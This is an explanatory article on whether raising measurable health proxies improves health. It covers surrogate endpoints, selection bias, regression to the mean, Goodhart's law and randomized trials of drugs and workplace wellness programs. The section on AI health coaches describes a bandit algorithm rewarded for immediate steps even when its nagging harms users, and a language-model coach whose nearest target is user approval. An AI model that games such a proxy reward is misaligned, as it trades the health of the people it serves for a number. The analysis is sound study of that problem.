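# Optimizing Measurable Health Proxies: Does It Improve Health?

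## What a health proxy is and why raising one may not improve health

A health proxy is a measurable quantity, such as daily steps, body weight or blood sugar, that stands in for health. Health itself is hard to measure, and changes in it can take years to appear. A person who takes up walking at forty may wait thirty years to learn whether it postponed a heart attack, and even then cannot know what would have happened otherwise, but can check a step count the same day. Watches, workplace wellness programs, insurers and, more recently, AI coaches therefore encourage people to improve these numbers, on the assumption that their health will improve too. Sometimes it does, but when it does not, the usual reasons are that the people taking part were healthier to begin with, that somebody raised the number without changing the behavior it was meant to measure, that the number made people anxious,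 or that the gain was real but too small to matter.

Drug researchers faced this problem long before smartwatches existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. A health outcome is what matters to the person: living longer, avoiding illness, functioning and feeling well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) maintain a shared glossary, the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, 2016), which similarly defines a clinical outcome as one that reflects how an individual "feels, functions or survives". A cholesterol reading is not a health outcome, and when researchers use it in place of one in a clinical trial, they call it a surrogate endpoint.

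Blood pressure is the standard example of a successful health proxy. Many randomized trials, which assign people to treatments by chance to isolate the treatment's effect, have shown that lowering systolic pressure (the upper figure in a reading) with a range of drugs prevents strokes. The FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* explains that companies can therefore test a new drug by measuring blood pressure instead of strokes, which makes the trial smaller and quicker. The agency classifies such substitute measures, called surrogates, as candidate, reasonably likely or validated, depending on the evidence behind them. Between 2010 and 2012, it approved 45 percent of new drugs on the basis of a surrogate.

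A marker must do more than correlate with an outcome to earn the top rank. A 2025 review, *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*, states the regulatory requirement strictly: the treatment's effect on the marker must fully capture its effect on the outcome. Blood sugar would fail this requirement for a pill that lowers it but harms the heart in another way, however closely blood sugar tracks heart disease in the general population.

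Companies mostly don't have to put consumer health numbers through this test. *Digital health tools and point solutions* (Langer, Shaw and Glover, 2026) explains that US law exempts software meant only to encourage a healthy lifestyle from regulation as a medical device. The FDA warns in its guidance that falling under its wellness policy does not establish that a product is safe or works. So a company can sell a sleep score without showing that people who raise it become healthier.

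### Three causal patterns

Suppose that people who walk 10,000 steps a day have fewer heart attacks than people who walk 4,000. Any of three arrangements could produce that:

- proxy → health
- health → proxy
- proxy ← third factor → health

Step count could be correlated with heart health for three reasons. If walking protects the heart, anyone who walks more benefits. If people with failing hearts walk less because they get breathless, the low count is a symptom, and coaxing them into more steps doesn't treat the disease. If a third factor, such as a job with free evenings and a safe park nearby, gives people both more steps and healthier hearts, someone who walks more without the job or the park doesn't get that benefit.

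All three arrangements can produce the same correlation, and steps probably involve a bit of each, so we need to estimate how much each contributes. Suppose people who walk 10,000 steps a day have 10 fewer heart attacks per 1,000 people than those who walk 4,000, and illness and circumstances account for 7 of the 10. A program that got everyone in the second group to walk 10,000 steps could then be expected to prevent 3 heart attacks per 1,000 people. Anyone who estimated its benefit from the raw comparison would overstate it by a factor of more than three.

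### Comparisons that mislead

The third-factor pattern is most misleading when people choose whether to take part in a program. Suppose a company has 100 workers. Fifty are active and cost the health plan $2,000 each a year, and the other fifty are inactive and cost $4,000 each. The company buys a wellness program that has no effect, and 40 active and 10 inactive workers join. Those who join cost an average of (40 × $2,000 + 10 × $4,000) / 50 = $2,400, and those who don't cost an average of (10 × $2,000 + 40 × $4,000) / 50 = $3,600. The program seems to save $1,200 per person, but this is entirely a selection effect, a difference between users and non-users that existed before the program started.

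The saving disappears if the company offers the program to workers chosen at random, as economists at the University of Illinois did with real employees. If it invites 50 workers, about 25 of them active, they cost an average of $3,000 each, the same as the 50 who weren't invited. The comparison has to include everyone in the group they were assigned to, even those who never took part, which researchers call an intention-to-treat analysis. If only half of the invited workers join, in the same proportions as before (20 active, 5 inactive), the joiners again cost an average of $2,400 each, and comparing only them with the control group would show a saving of $600.

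Real programs can filter out a much larger share of people than this. Langer and colleagues describe an illustrative diabetes program with 1,000 eligible patients. The vendor tries to contact 900, reaches 300, signs up 200 and ends with 50 who use the tool. Depending on how it defines "engagement rate", the vendor can truthfully report 94 percent or 5 percent. Any good result among the final 50 would come from the patients most willing to persist.

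A before-after comparison follows the same people before and during a program, with no control group. Each person serves as their own baseline, but regression to the mean can still distort the results. Any single measurement reflects both a person's usual level and chance variation that day or year. People with extreme values have, on average, had extreme luck, which does not repeat when they are measured again. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* (Linden, 2013) shows this in chronically ill members of a health plan over two years in which nobody ran a program for them. Average costs for the costliest fifth fell from roughly $20,000 to $27,000 in the first year, depending on the disease, to between $7,000 and $10,000 in the second. Average costs for the least costly fifth rose from under $300 to between $4,700 and $8,000.

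For normally distributed data, one can calculate in advance how much a high-risk group will appear to improve even if the program does nothing. The expected fall is C × σ × (1 − ρ), where σ is the spread of the first measurement, ρ is the correlation between the first and second, and C grows as the cutoff for "high risk" becomes more extreme. With a spread of $1,350 and a program aimed at the top fifth (C ≈ 1.4), costs fall by about $1,417 when ρ is 0.25 and by $472 when it is 0.75. A useless program therefore looks more effective when the measure is less stable over time. With skewed data, the change can be larger than the formula predicts. In the control group of a health-coaching study, Linden found that the 34 people with the lowest physical-health scores rose from 36.7 to 44.9 points in three months without coaching, compared with a predicted rise of 3.4 points.

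Experienced people have mistaken a drop in hospital use for the effect of a program. The Camden Coalition in New Jersey ran a "hotspotting" program that gave about 90 days of intensive social and medical help to patients with very high hospital use, and their hospital use fell. The economist Amy Finkelstein then led a randomized trial of the program (Finkelstein, 2020). The health-policy outlet Tradeoffs reports that nearly two-thirds of the 800 patients were back in the hospital within 180 days, whether or not they got the help. In an interview quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *A Clinical Trial Examines the Phenomenon of Healthcare "Hotspotting"*, Finkelstein said that anyone looking only at the patients who got the program would have credited it with a huge reduction in readmissions, but in the control group "you see the exact same pattern".

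Regression to the mean also affects people who buy a tracker after their laziest month. *Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data* lists a second problem with before-after comparisons, which often affects these people too: other things change in the meantime. Someone who starts in January has more evening daylight by May, and may be more active for that reason. Random assignment deals with both problems because luck and daylight affect the two groups equally on average.

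Even a sound comparison can make a trivial effect look impressive. Langer and colleagues imagine two diabetes apps. One lowers average HbA1c, a blood marker of sugar levels over the past few months, from 8.0 to 7.8 percent, and its competitor lowers it to 7.9 percent. The first vendor can advertise a 100 percent better improvement, although the results differ by a tenth of a percentage point.

### Goodhart's law in four variants

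Goodhart's law concerns what happens once a measure becomes a target. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. People now mostly quote the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, argue that the phrase covers four different mechanisms.

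In the regressional variant, selecting on an imperfect proxy means selecting partly for noise. If an employer gives a prize for last night's ten best sleep scores, some winners will be good sleepers and others will have had lucky readings, so the winners' scores will tend to drop tonight. This is regression to the mean again, and it affects every inexact measure to some degree.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimizing a proxy pushes people into a range where its usual relationship with health no longer holds. Among people with obesity, a lower weight usually goes with better health, but a very low weight can be a sign of starvation. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this kind of change in the relationship from a milder case, in which the assumed relationship was only an approximation to begin with. For example, a coach that assumes every extra thousand steps adds the same benefit will keep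 demanding more after the benefit has levelled off.

The causal variant arises when someone changes the proxy by means other than improving health. Fit people tend to have a low resting heart rate. Beta blockers, a common type of heart drug, also lower resting heart rate, but they do not make people fit. They have medical uses, but the lower heart rate they produce looks the same on a chart as one produced by training.

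Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. In a well-known story that may be invented, the British in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Similarly, an employee who earns a bonus for steps might clip the tracker to a dog. Gaming means raising the measured number without improving the behavior or health it is meant to reflect.

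*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional kind does not feel like what the original law was about. The second objection has some force for health, because grouping regressional error with the other kinds hides the difference between a proxy that overstates a benefit and one that leads to harm. Regressional error makes a sleep program look better than it is, but people with higher scores still sleep better on average, whereas the starving dieter is worse off than before.

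### Why large errors matter more when the pressure is high

The model M = G + ξ makes that difference precise, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that what happens to the goal among the cases with the highest measure depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur.

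If the error follows a bell curve, huge errors are so rare that a very high score on the measure still mostly reflects a high value of the goal. If the goal's variance is four times the error's, each extra point on the measure comes with 0.8 extra points of the goal on average, even at very high scores. The correlation between the measure and the goal among top scorers shrinks, but extremely slowly.

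A heavy-tailed error is usually small but occasionally enormous. Suppose people walk about 7,000 steps a day, give or take 2,000, and their trackers are accurate except on one day in a thousand, when a rattling bus adds 30,000 steps. A reading of 11,000 almost certainly comes from a long walk, while a reading of 37,000 comes from a bus ride. An insurer that rewards readings above 10,000 therefore mostly rewards walking. If it raises the threshold to 30,000, it rewards bus rides instead, and the people who qualify have walked only the average 7,000 steps. Raising the target makes the result worse because, beyond a certain point, only the error can produce a high enough reading.

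El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when raising the measure further doesn't help the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. For thick-tailed errors, they suggest as a rule of thumb that the selected top fraction be no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between measure and goal. At a correlation of 0.9, which most health researchers would consider very good, this means selecting at least the top 49 percent. At 0.99 the limit is 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. For bell-curve errors, their corresponding rule allows selecting as few as roughly one case in fifty billion at a correlation of 0.99.

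These results assume that the error is unrelated to the goal, which is doubtful even in the bus example, since a day on a bus is a day spent sitting. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. When the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, raising the measure still raises the goal. The paper also constructs a case in which large errors occur together with low values of the goal. In that case, maximizing the measure drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has the lighter tail. The rule to beware of heavy-tailed errors is therefore less reliable when errors accompany unhealthy days than when they occur at random.

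### How an AI health coach works

An insurer sets a target once a year, while software can adjust its pressure for each user several times a day. An AI health coach is software that uses a learning algorithm or a language model to turn personal health data into advice or prompts. In Timmerman Report's *The Narrative Machine* (2026), the columnist David Shaywitz describes the industry's plan as collecting data, analyzing it with AI and returning personal coaching that improves as more data comes in.

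A typical fitness watch contains an accelerometer, which registers wrist movements, and a small light with a detector that picks up the pulse through the skin. Software converts these signals into estimates, such as 3,100 steps so far, a heart rate of 68, and sleep since 11:40. It infers sleep from stillness and pulse. A formula then combines several estimates into a score, perhaps 74 out of 100, using weights that the manufacturer chose.

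Next the coach chooses which message to send, if any. If the system learns from its users, it then records a reward, the number its algorithm is designed to maximize. The reward might be the steps a user takes in the half hour after a message.

One common way to connect message and reward is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that picks an action for the current situation, receives the reward and adjusts its later picks. The name comes from the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, because a gambler with several machines to choose from has to play them to find out which pays best. Suppose the user has been sitting for two hours on a dry afternoon. The algorithm can suggest a walk, send praise or stay quiet, and at first it chooses among the three roughly at random. If, over many afternoons, suggesting a walk brings 260 more steps than silence in dry weather but only 40 more in rain, the algorithm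 will come to suggest walks mainly when it is dry. The random choices matter for the same reason as the lottery among the 100 workers. Without them, a coach that always sent its message at half past five would seem to have caused the steps people take walking home from work.

A plain contextual bandit scores each choice only by its immediate reward. If a nagging message yields 200 steps today but leads the user to mute the app next week, the algorithm still records a success. Designers can build a penalty for this into the reward, or they can track a guardrail measure, such as anxiety or injury, to catch harm while the rewarded measure is rising.

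Coaches built on a language model may work differently. Developers train the model, partly on people's judgments of its answers, before users talk to it about their sleep or pulse. Such a coach may have no reward tied to the user's body, in which case the nearest thing to a target is whether people like its replies.

### How widely people use them

Wearables are now common in the United States. *穿戴裝置越來越普及，醫療端卻無法充分利用收集的大量數據* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site TechNews, reports that Yale researchers analyzed three rounds of a national survey with 17,395 respondents and found that use rose from 30.2 percent of adults in 2020 to 41.1 percent in 2024. WBUR's *Why wearable smart devices like the Oura Ring are getting more popular* (2026) describes a newer survey that put ownership at nearly 60 percent. The figures need not conflict, since they are two years apart and ownership includes devices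 that people don't use.

In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a House subcommittee that his department would run a large advertising campaign for wearables and that he hoped every American would be wearing one within four years.

Many people also take their health questions to general chatbots. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports on a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults. Nearly all of those who used chatbots for health said the information was helpful. These are self-reports, and people who found the information useless have presumably stopped using chatbots for health.

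Wearables sell well, but the evidence that they improve health is limited. Shaywitz, in Timmerman Report's *Wellness Tech* (2026), cites reviews from 2022 and 2025 that found solid evidence that wearables slightly increase physical activity, but mixed results for health. Olsen (2026), in *More Americans own wearables, connected health devices*, reports from a survey by the investment and research firm Rock Health that users are typically healthier and wealthier than other adults. Comparing the medical bills of people with and without a smartwatch therefore means comparing workers who were already active with workers who were not.

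## Drug trials in which the marker improved and the patients did not

Large randomized drug trials provide the best evidence of what happens when a treatment changes a health proxy, because they follow patients long enough to count heart attacks and deaths. In several, the drug changed the marker as doctors had hoped, but the patients did no better or died more often.

### Irregular heartbeats

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. By the 1980s, several studies had shown that survivors with more of these beats were more likely to die, even among people whose hearts pumped equally well. Some drugs could suppress the beats, so doctors expected them to prevent sudden deaths. Manufacturers estimated that by April 1989 more than 200,000 people in the United States were taking encainide or flecainide, two of these drugs (Maloney,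 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*).

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began enrolling patients in 1987, tested that expectation under conditions that favored the drugs. According to the trial record on Veeva, a clinical-trials website, doctors first tried the drugs on every patient and kept only the patients who responded. Researchers then gave 755 of these patients encainide or flecainide and 743 a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch reports that after an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs and 26 on the placebo had died. The death rates were 8.3 percent and 3.5 percent, a difference of about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

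The death rate more than doubled, so the drugs must also have done something harmful. Suppressing the extra beats would have left the rate unchanged if they were only a symptom of a damaged heart. Maloney explains that drugs of this kind can turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm, or make one more likely when part of the heart runs short of blood. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* adds that rhythm disturbances and episodes of poor blood supply were about as common in both groups but killed more of the patients on the drugs. The investigators never established the exact mechanism. They continued with a third drug, moricizine, but had to stop that part too because of excess deaths.

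Beta blockers were already known to help similar patients survive, apparently for reasons unrelated to the extra beats. A doctor who chose drugs by how well they suppressed those beats could easily have passed over beta blockers.

### HDL cholesterol

HDL cholesterol, often called "good" cholesterol, looked like a promising target because people with more of it have fewer heart attacks. The drug dalcetrapib raises it by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. In *Effects of dalcetrapib in patients with a recent acute coronary syndrome*, Schwartz, Olsson and colleagues (2012) gave the drug or a placebo to 15,871 people who had recently had a heart attack or a similar emergency. HDL rose by 31 to 40 percent with dalcetrapib and by 4 to 11 percent with the placebo. Over a median of 31 months, 8.3 percent of the dalcetrapib group and 8.0 percent of the placebo group had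 a heart attack, stroke or other event the trial counted. Given the margin of error, the drug could have reduced the risk of these events by at most about 7 percent. The safety board recommended stopping the trial because the drug had little chance of proving useful.

Dalcetrapib barely changed LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, and raised systolic blood pressure by only 0.6 mm Hg, so the trial came close to testing the effect of raising HDL alone. *Unravelling HDL* describes a trial with 15,067 patients in which torcetrapib, an earlier drug of the same type, raised HDL by 72 percent and lowered LDL by nearly 25 percent, yet increased cardiovascular events by 25 percent and also increased deaths. According to *Obicetrapib*, researchers later discovered that torcetrapib raised blood pressure and levels of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt.

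Niacin, a vitamin that raises HDL in a different way, also failed to prevent cardiovascular events when doctors added it to a statin. The most likely explanation is that the amount of cholesterol in HDL does not itself protect the heart, and that people with high HDL are healthier for other reasons. Torcetrapib's failure is harder to explain this way because the drug also lowered LDL, which is a much better marker, though even a good marker can be misleading when a drug has other effects.

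### Blood sugar

Among people with type 2 diabetes, those with higher HbA1c have more heart disease. *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reports the ACCORD trial, which tested whether lowering HbA1c to a normal level would help. The trial included 10,251 patients at high risk of heart disease, with a median HbA1c of 8.1 percent. Half received intensive treatment, with a target below 6.0 percent, and half received standard treatment, with a target of 7.0 to 7.9 percent. Within a year the medians were 6.4 and 7.5 percent. After an average of 3.5 years, 257 patients in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group, and the investigators ended the intensive treatment.

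The intensive group had fewer nonfatal heart attacks (186 against 235) but more cardiovascular deaths (135 against 94). The treatment would have looked like a success if the trial had counted only blood sugar and nonfatal heart attacks.

Nobody has convincingly explained the deaths. *Does intensive therapy of type 2 diabetes help or harm?* (Hoogwerf, 2008), written by one of the trial's investigators, considers episodes of low blood sugar, weight gain, particular drugs and the stress of the regimen as possible causes. It reports that the analyses did not support any of the first three. The researchers didn't measure stress, although patients often heard that their HbA1c was "too high" when it was already well below the level guidelines recommended.

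*Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality* (2010) links the excess deaths to HbA1c that stayed above 7 percent despite intensive treatment, which counts against the obvious explanation that doctors pushed blood sugar too low. The danger may have come from escalating treatment for people who weren't responding to it. But patients were not randomly assigned to have persistently high blood sugar, and those who did may have been sicker to begin with. A later re-analysis, *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, adjusts for patients who switched treatment and, as its title indicates, reaches a more favorable conclusion.

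Two other trials, ADVANCE and the Veterans Affairs Diabetes Trial (VADT), help narrow the possible explanations. The figures come from *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*, and each pair lists the intensive group first.

| Trial | Patients | HbA1c at start | HbA1c at end | Severe low blood sugar | Deaths with intensive treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCORD | 10,251 | 8.1% | 6.4% vs 7.5% | 16.2% vs 5.1% | 22% higher |
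| ADVANCE | 11,140 | 7.2% | 6.4% vs 7.0% | 2.7% vs 1.0% | 7% lower, not significant |
| VADT | 1,791 | 9.5% | 6.9% vs 8.4% | 21.1% vs 9.9% | 6.5% higher, not significant |

ADVANCE reached the same HbA1c as ACCORD without extra deaths, so an HbA1c of 6.4 percent can't be deadly in itself. ADVANCE's patients started closer to the target, and far fewer had severe low blood sugar. The ACCORD result could also be partly luck, since a difference that large would turn up about one time in 25 if the treatment had no effect on deaths. Still, none of the three trials showed that intensive treatment saves lives.

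How doctors lower blood sugar also seems to matter. In an older British trial that Hoogwerf reviews, obese patients on the drug metformin died at a rate of 13.5 per 1,000 a year, compared with 18.9 among those whose doctors aimed for low blood sugar using insulin or older pills, and 20.6 among those on conventional treatment, mainly diet.

### Blood pressure and LDL cholesterol

Lowering a marker can also help patients a great deal. In the Systolic Blood Pressure Intervention Trial (SPRINT), Wright, Williamson and colleagues (2015) studied 9,361 people aged 50 or over who had a raised risk of heart disease but no diabetes or previous stroke. Doctors aimed for a systolic pressure below 120 mm Hg in one group and below 140 in the other. After a year, the averages were 121.4 and 136.2, and patients in the lower-target group were taking about one more drug each than those in the other group.

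This trial also ended early, but this time because the intensive group was doing better. Each year 1.65 percent of that group had a heart attack, stroke, heart failure or another of the trial's main outcomes, compared with 2.19 percent of the standard group. The intensive group had 155 deaths and the standard group had 210. Doctors had to treat 90 people intensively for a little over three years to prevent one death. Stopping early can exaggerate a benefit if chance happens to favor the treatment at that point, but the NHS's summary of the *Final Report of a Trial of Intensive versus Standard Blood-Pressure Control* still showed the advantage.

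The lower target also caused more cases of fainting, dangerously low blood pressure and acute kidney injury. It may not suit everyone. In the ACCORD trial, which compared the same two blood pressure targets in people with diabetes, the lower one reduced strokes but not major cardiovascular events overall.

The evidence on LDL cholesterol comes from many more trials. *Servindo a Dois Mestres*, a Portuguese-language article on the statin evidence, describes a pooled analysis of 26 trials with about 170,000 patients, in which the rate of major cardiovascular events fell by 22 percent for each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL. Other drugs that lower LDL seem to work about as well per unit. *Lipid-Targeted Atherosclerotic Risk Reduction in Older Adults* cites an analysis of 29 trials in people aged 75 and over, in which events fell by 26 percent per mmol/L, with no significant difference between statins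 and the other drugs. Because these drugs work in different ways, their similar results suggest that the benefit comes from lowering LDL rather than from some other effect of statins.

### How researchers validate a surrogate

Agencies that decide which treatments to pay for commonly rank the evidence for a surrogate on three levels, set out in *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*. The lowest level requires a plausible biological reason for the marker to matter. The middle level requires evidence that patients with better marker values have better outcomes. The highest level requires randomized trials showing that a treatment's effect on the marker predicts its effect on the outcome. Extra heartbeats and HDL had good evidence at the lower two levels.

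For the highest level, researchers collect trials that measured both things and treat each trial as one data point. If α is a treatment's effect on the marker and β its effect on the outcome, they fit a line:

β = a + b × α

The marker is a good surrogate if the points lie close to the line and a is near zero. If a is far from zero, treatments affect the outcome even when they do not change the marker.

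Three drugs raised HDL but did not significantly reduce cardiovascular events. Niacin raised HDL by 14 to 20 percent, according to *Randomized Evaluation of the Effects of Anacetrapib through Lipid-modification (REVEAL)*, and had no effect on events. Dalcetrapib raised it by roughly 30 percent more than the placebo did, also without a significant effect on events. Torcetrapib raised it by 72 percent and increased events by a quarter. Three drugs are too few for a formal test of whether larger increases in HDL prevent more heart attacks, but these results don't suggest that they do.

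According to *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care considers a surrogate highly reliable if treatments' effects on the marker and on the outcome have a correlation across trials of at least 0.85, even at the low end of the margin of error. Effects on the marker then account for at least 72 percent of the variation in effects on the outcome. If even the high end is 0.70 or less, the institute considers the surrogate invalid. The article also recommends validating a surrogate separately for each class of drug, a precaution supported by the torcetrapib results.

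This is a demanding test, and researchers disagree about how well even LDL does on it. *Servindo a Dois Mestres* also describes an analysis by Byrne and colleagues, who used one average per trial instead of individual patients' records and found no statistically significant association between the size of the LDL reduction and the effect on heart attacks. Using averages discards much of the information, so such an analysis can easily miss a real relationship. Statins do prevent heart attacks, and the dispute is about how closely that benefit follows the fall in LDL.

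Many markers that regulators accept have never had a published test of this kind. The FDA keeps a table of surrogates that companies can use as the main endpoint of a drug trial. *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024), a study led by the epidemiologist Joshua Wallach, searched for pooled analyses of trials supporting 37 of these surrogates, covering 32 chronic diseases other than cancer. According to Wonder (2024), it found none for 22 of them (59 percent), and few of the analyses for the other 15 reported strong evidence. A missing analysis doesn't prove that a marker is bad, and for some diseases there may be too few trials to pool. Wallach told RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that there is "currently no gold standard" for judging these markers.

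*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examines 18 cancer drug appraisals by England's NICE that together relied on 37 surrogates. The appraisals cited evidence from randomized trials for 11 of these, only clinical opinion for 12 and nothing for 7.

### Heart rate variability and "health age"

Few consumer metrics have been tested even this much. Heart rate variability, the slight variation in the time between heartbeats, tends to be higher in fitter people. Months of endurance training can raise it, but so can a few minutes of slow breathing. Even if trials showed that endurance training both raises variability and prevents heart disease, slow breathing might not prevent it.

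A "health age" combines several measurements into one number. One way to calculate it is to use those measurements to estimate a person's risk of dying, then report the age at which an average person has the same risk. Such a number can predict deaths accurately and still lead to bad advice. Age, pumping strength and the number of extra heartbeats each helped to predict deaths among the kind of patients who entered CAST, so someone in 1987 could have combined them into a reasonably predictive "heart age". By suppressing the extra heartbeats, encainide would have lowered those patients' heart age while more than doubling their risk of dying.

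Testing a smartwatch score against illness and death would be expensive. SPRINT recorded 562 main events among 9,361 people at high risk. If smartwatch buyers have a tenth of that risk, a trial would need about 94,000 of them to record as many events in the same time. A company with a smaller budget could test whether people who improve their score sleep better or climb stairs more easily, since functioning and feeling well are also health outcomes.

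## Workplace wellness programs tested by random assignment

Workplace wellness programs are easier to test than smartwatch scores because employers and their insurers already keep records of sick days and medical bills. A typical program measures employees' weight, blood pressure and blood markers, asks about their habits, and offers classes meant to improve them. *Effects of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health, Health Beliefs* (Reif, Chan and colleagues, 2020) reports that 84 percent of large US firms with health benefits had such a program in 2019. Employers hope to reduce medical costs and absence, and many early studies reported that the programs did so. Two large randomized trials, one at the University of Illinois and one at the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club, found neither benefit.

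### The Illinois Workplace Wellness Study

In July 2016, researchers invited 12,459 employees of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign to complete a 15-minute survey for a $30 gift card, and 4,834 did. The researchers randomly assigned 3,300 of the respondents to a treatment group, which could join a new wellness program called iThrive, and the other 1,534 to a control group, which could not (Jones, Molitor and Reif, *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, 2019).

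The program began with a screening, in which a clinician measured each person's height, weight, waist and blood pressure and tested a drop of blood for cholesterol, triglycerides and glucose. Employees then answered an online questionnaire about their habits and received a scorecard with suggested improvements. Those who completed both steps could sign up for one activity in the fall and another in the spring. The options were an online challenge, a telephone line for quitting smoking, and classes in weight management, tai chi, fitness and managing a chronic disease. Most classes lasted 6 to 12 weeks, and employees could take part during paid time off.

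The researchers randomized the payments too. A third of the treatment group earned nothing for the screening and questionnaire, a third earned $100 and a third earned $200. Within each third, half could earn $25 for each activity they completed and half could earn $75. Someone who did everything in the first year earned between $50 and $350. The program ran for a second year with smaller payments.

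### Who took part

In the first year, 56 percent of the treatment group completed the screening and questionnaire, 27 percent completed a fall activity, and 22 percent completed a spring activity. These rates are fairly high for a wellness program. In a survey of employers with such programs, fewer than half of eligible employees completed a screening, and at most firms fewer than 20 percent joined an activity.

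Larger payments increased participation in screening, but with diminishing returns. In an earlier version of the paper, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2018) report that 46.9 percent of employees completed the screening and questionnaire for no payment, 58.5 percent for $100 and 62.5 percent for $200. The second $100 was poor value because most of it went to people who would have come for the first. It raised the average cost per person from $154 to $224 and brought in only 4 more people per 100, or $1,750 for each additional person screened. Paying for activities worked better, with an increase from $25 to $75 raising the share who completed a fall activity from 21 to 34 percent.

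In the 13 months before the program started, employees who later completed the screening and questionnaire averaged $115 a month less in medical spending than treatment-group members who didn't take part. The average for the whole treatment group was $479 a month. Participants were also more active. About 12 percent of the treatment group had run in the local marathon or one of its shorter races in the previous three years, and the share was 9 percentage points higher among participants than among non-participants. Participants also used the campus gym about two more days a year and were less likely to be among the lowest-paid quarter of employees.

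Employees with no medical bills tended to stay away from the program, as did those with very high bills, so it didn't simply attract the healthiest people. Participants were also less likely to work more than 50 hours a week, so spare time, as well as health, may have influenced who joined.

The payments may also have changed who took part. In the 2018 version, Jones and colleagues found that people paid $100 or $200 to be screened had previously spent $79 a month more on medical care than people screened without payment, although that difference could be due to chance. Larger payments for activities drew in people with lower medical spending. An employer that wants to reach less healthy workers might therefore do better to pay workers to be screened than to join activities.

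### Results after one and two years

After 12 months, Jones and colleagues compared everyone in the treatment group with everyone in the control group on 42 outcomes and found significant differences in two. People in the treatment group were more likely to say that they had ever had a health screening, as expected, since iThrive had just offered them one. They were also more likely to say that management made health and safety a priority. The program had no significant effect on medical spending, sick leave, promotions, gym visits or participation in the local races. It still had no significant effect on medical spending after 30 months.

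Reif and colleagues report that when clinicians examined employees after 24 months, average weight was 84.1 kg in the treatment group and 84.8 kg in the control group. Systolic blood pressure averaged 122.3 and 122.4 mm Hg, and LDL cholesterol averaged 101.7 and 101.2 mg/dL. Given the margin of error, the program could have lowered systolic pressure by at most about 1.5 mm Hg, a tenth of the difference between groups that doctors achieved with drugs in SPRINT. The groups also had similar rates of diagnosed diabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol, and similar numbers of visits to doctors and hospitals.

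These measurements have some weaknesses. Only 1,761 of the 4,834 people came to the final screening, although the attendance rate was almost the same in both groups and the attendees in each had similar characteristics at the start. The researchers also invited the control group to follow-up screenings, so any benefit of screening alone would have narrowed the gap between the groups. Some results were imprecise. The control group averaged 0.28 days with an emergency department visit over two years, and the data can't rule out that the program lowered this by 0.1, about a third.

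After two years, 92 percent of the treatment group said they had a primary care doctor, compared with 86 percent of the control group. When asked to estimate their own chances of having high cholesterol, high blood pressure, high blood sugar or obesity, the treatment group also gave slightly lower estimates overall, even though its measurements were no better. Employees apparently assumed that taking part had made them healthier.

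### The same data analyzed in two ways

Most earlier studies compared employees who joined a program with employees who didn't. Jones and colleagues made the same comparison within their treatment group, where everyone could join, to see whether the results matched those of the randomized comparison.

The two results aren't directly comparable, because the randomized comparison includes people who ignored the invitation. To estimate the effect per participant, the researchers essentially divided the difference between the groups by the share who took part. Medical spending was $10.80 a month higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and about 61 percent of the people in that calculation took part, so the estimated effect per participant was $10.80 / 0.61, or about $18 a month. This assumes that the invitation had no effect on people who didn't take it up.

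| First-year outcome | Participants compared with non-participants | Same comparison, adjusted | Randomized estimate | Randomized estimate, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | $137 lower | $104 lower | $18 higher | $52 higher |
| Share who ran in the 2017 local races | 5.9 points higher | 2.4 points higher | 0.3 points higher | 1.1 points lower |
| Campus gym visits per year | 3.5 more | 2.2 more | 0.1 fewer | 0.8 more |

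None of the randomized estimates in the table differs significantly from zero. Participants spent $137 a month less than nonparticipants, but the gap was already $115 before the program existed. An analyst who had only the first column would have credited the program with saving more than $1,600 per participant a year and persuading people to run.

Statistical adjustment reduced the problem but did not solve it. To adjust the figures, the researchers used a procedure that picks the most useful controls from a long list, including earlier medical spending, age, pay and survey answers about smoking, exercise and illness. Few company evaluations have data this detailed. Even with these controls, two employees of the same age with the same medical bills and habits can differ in how much they want to look after themselves, and the more motivated one is more likely to sign up.

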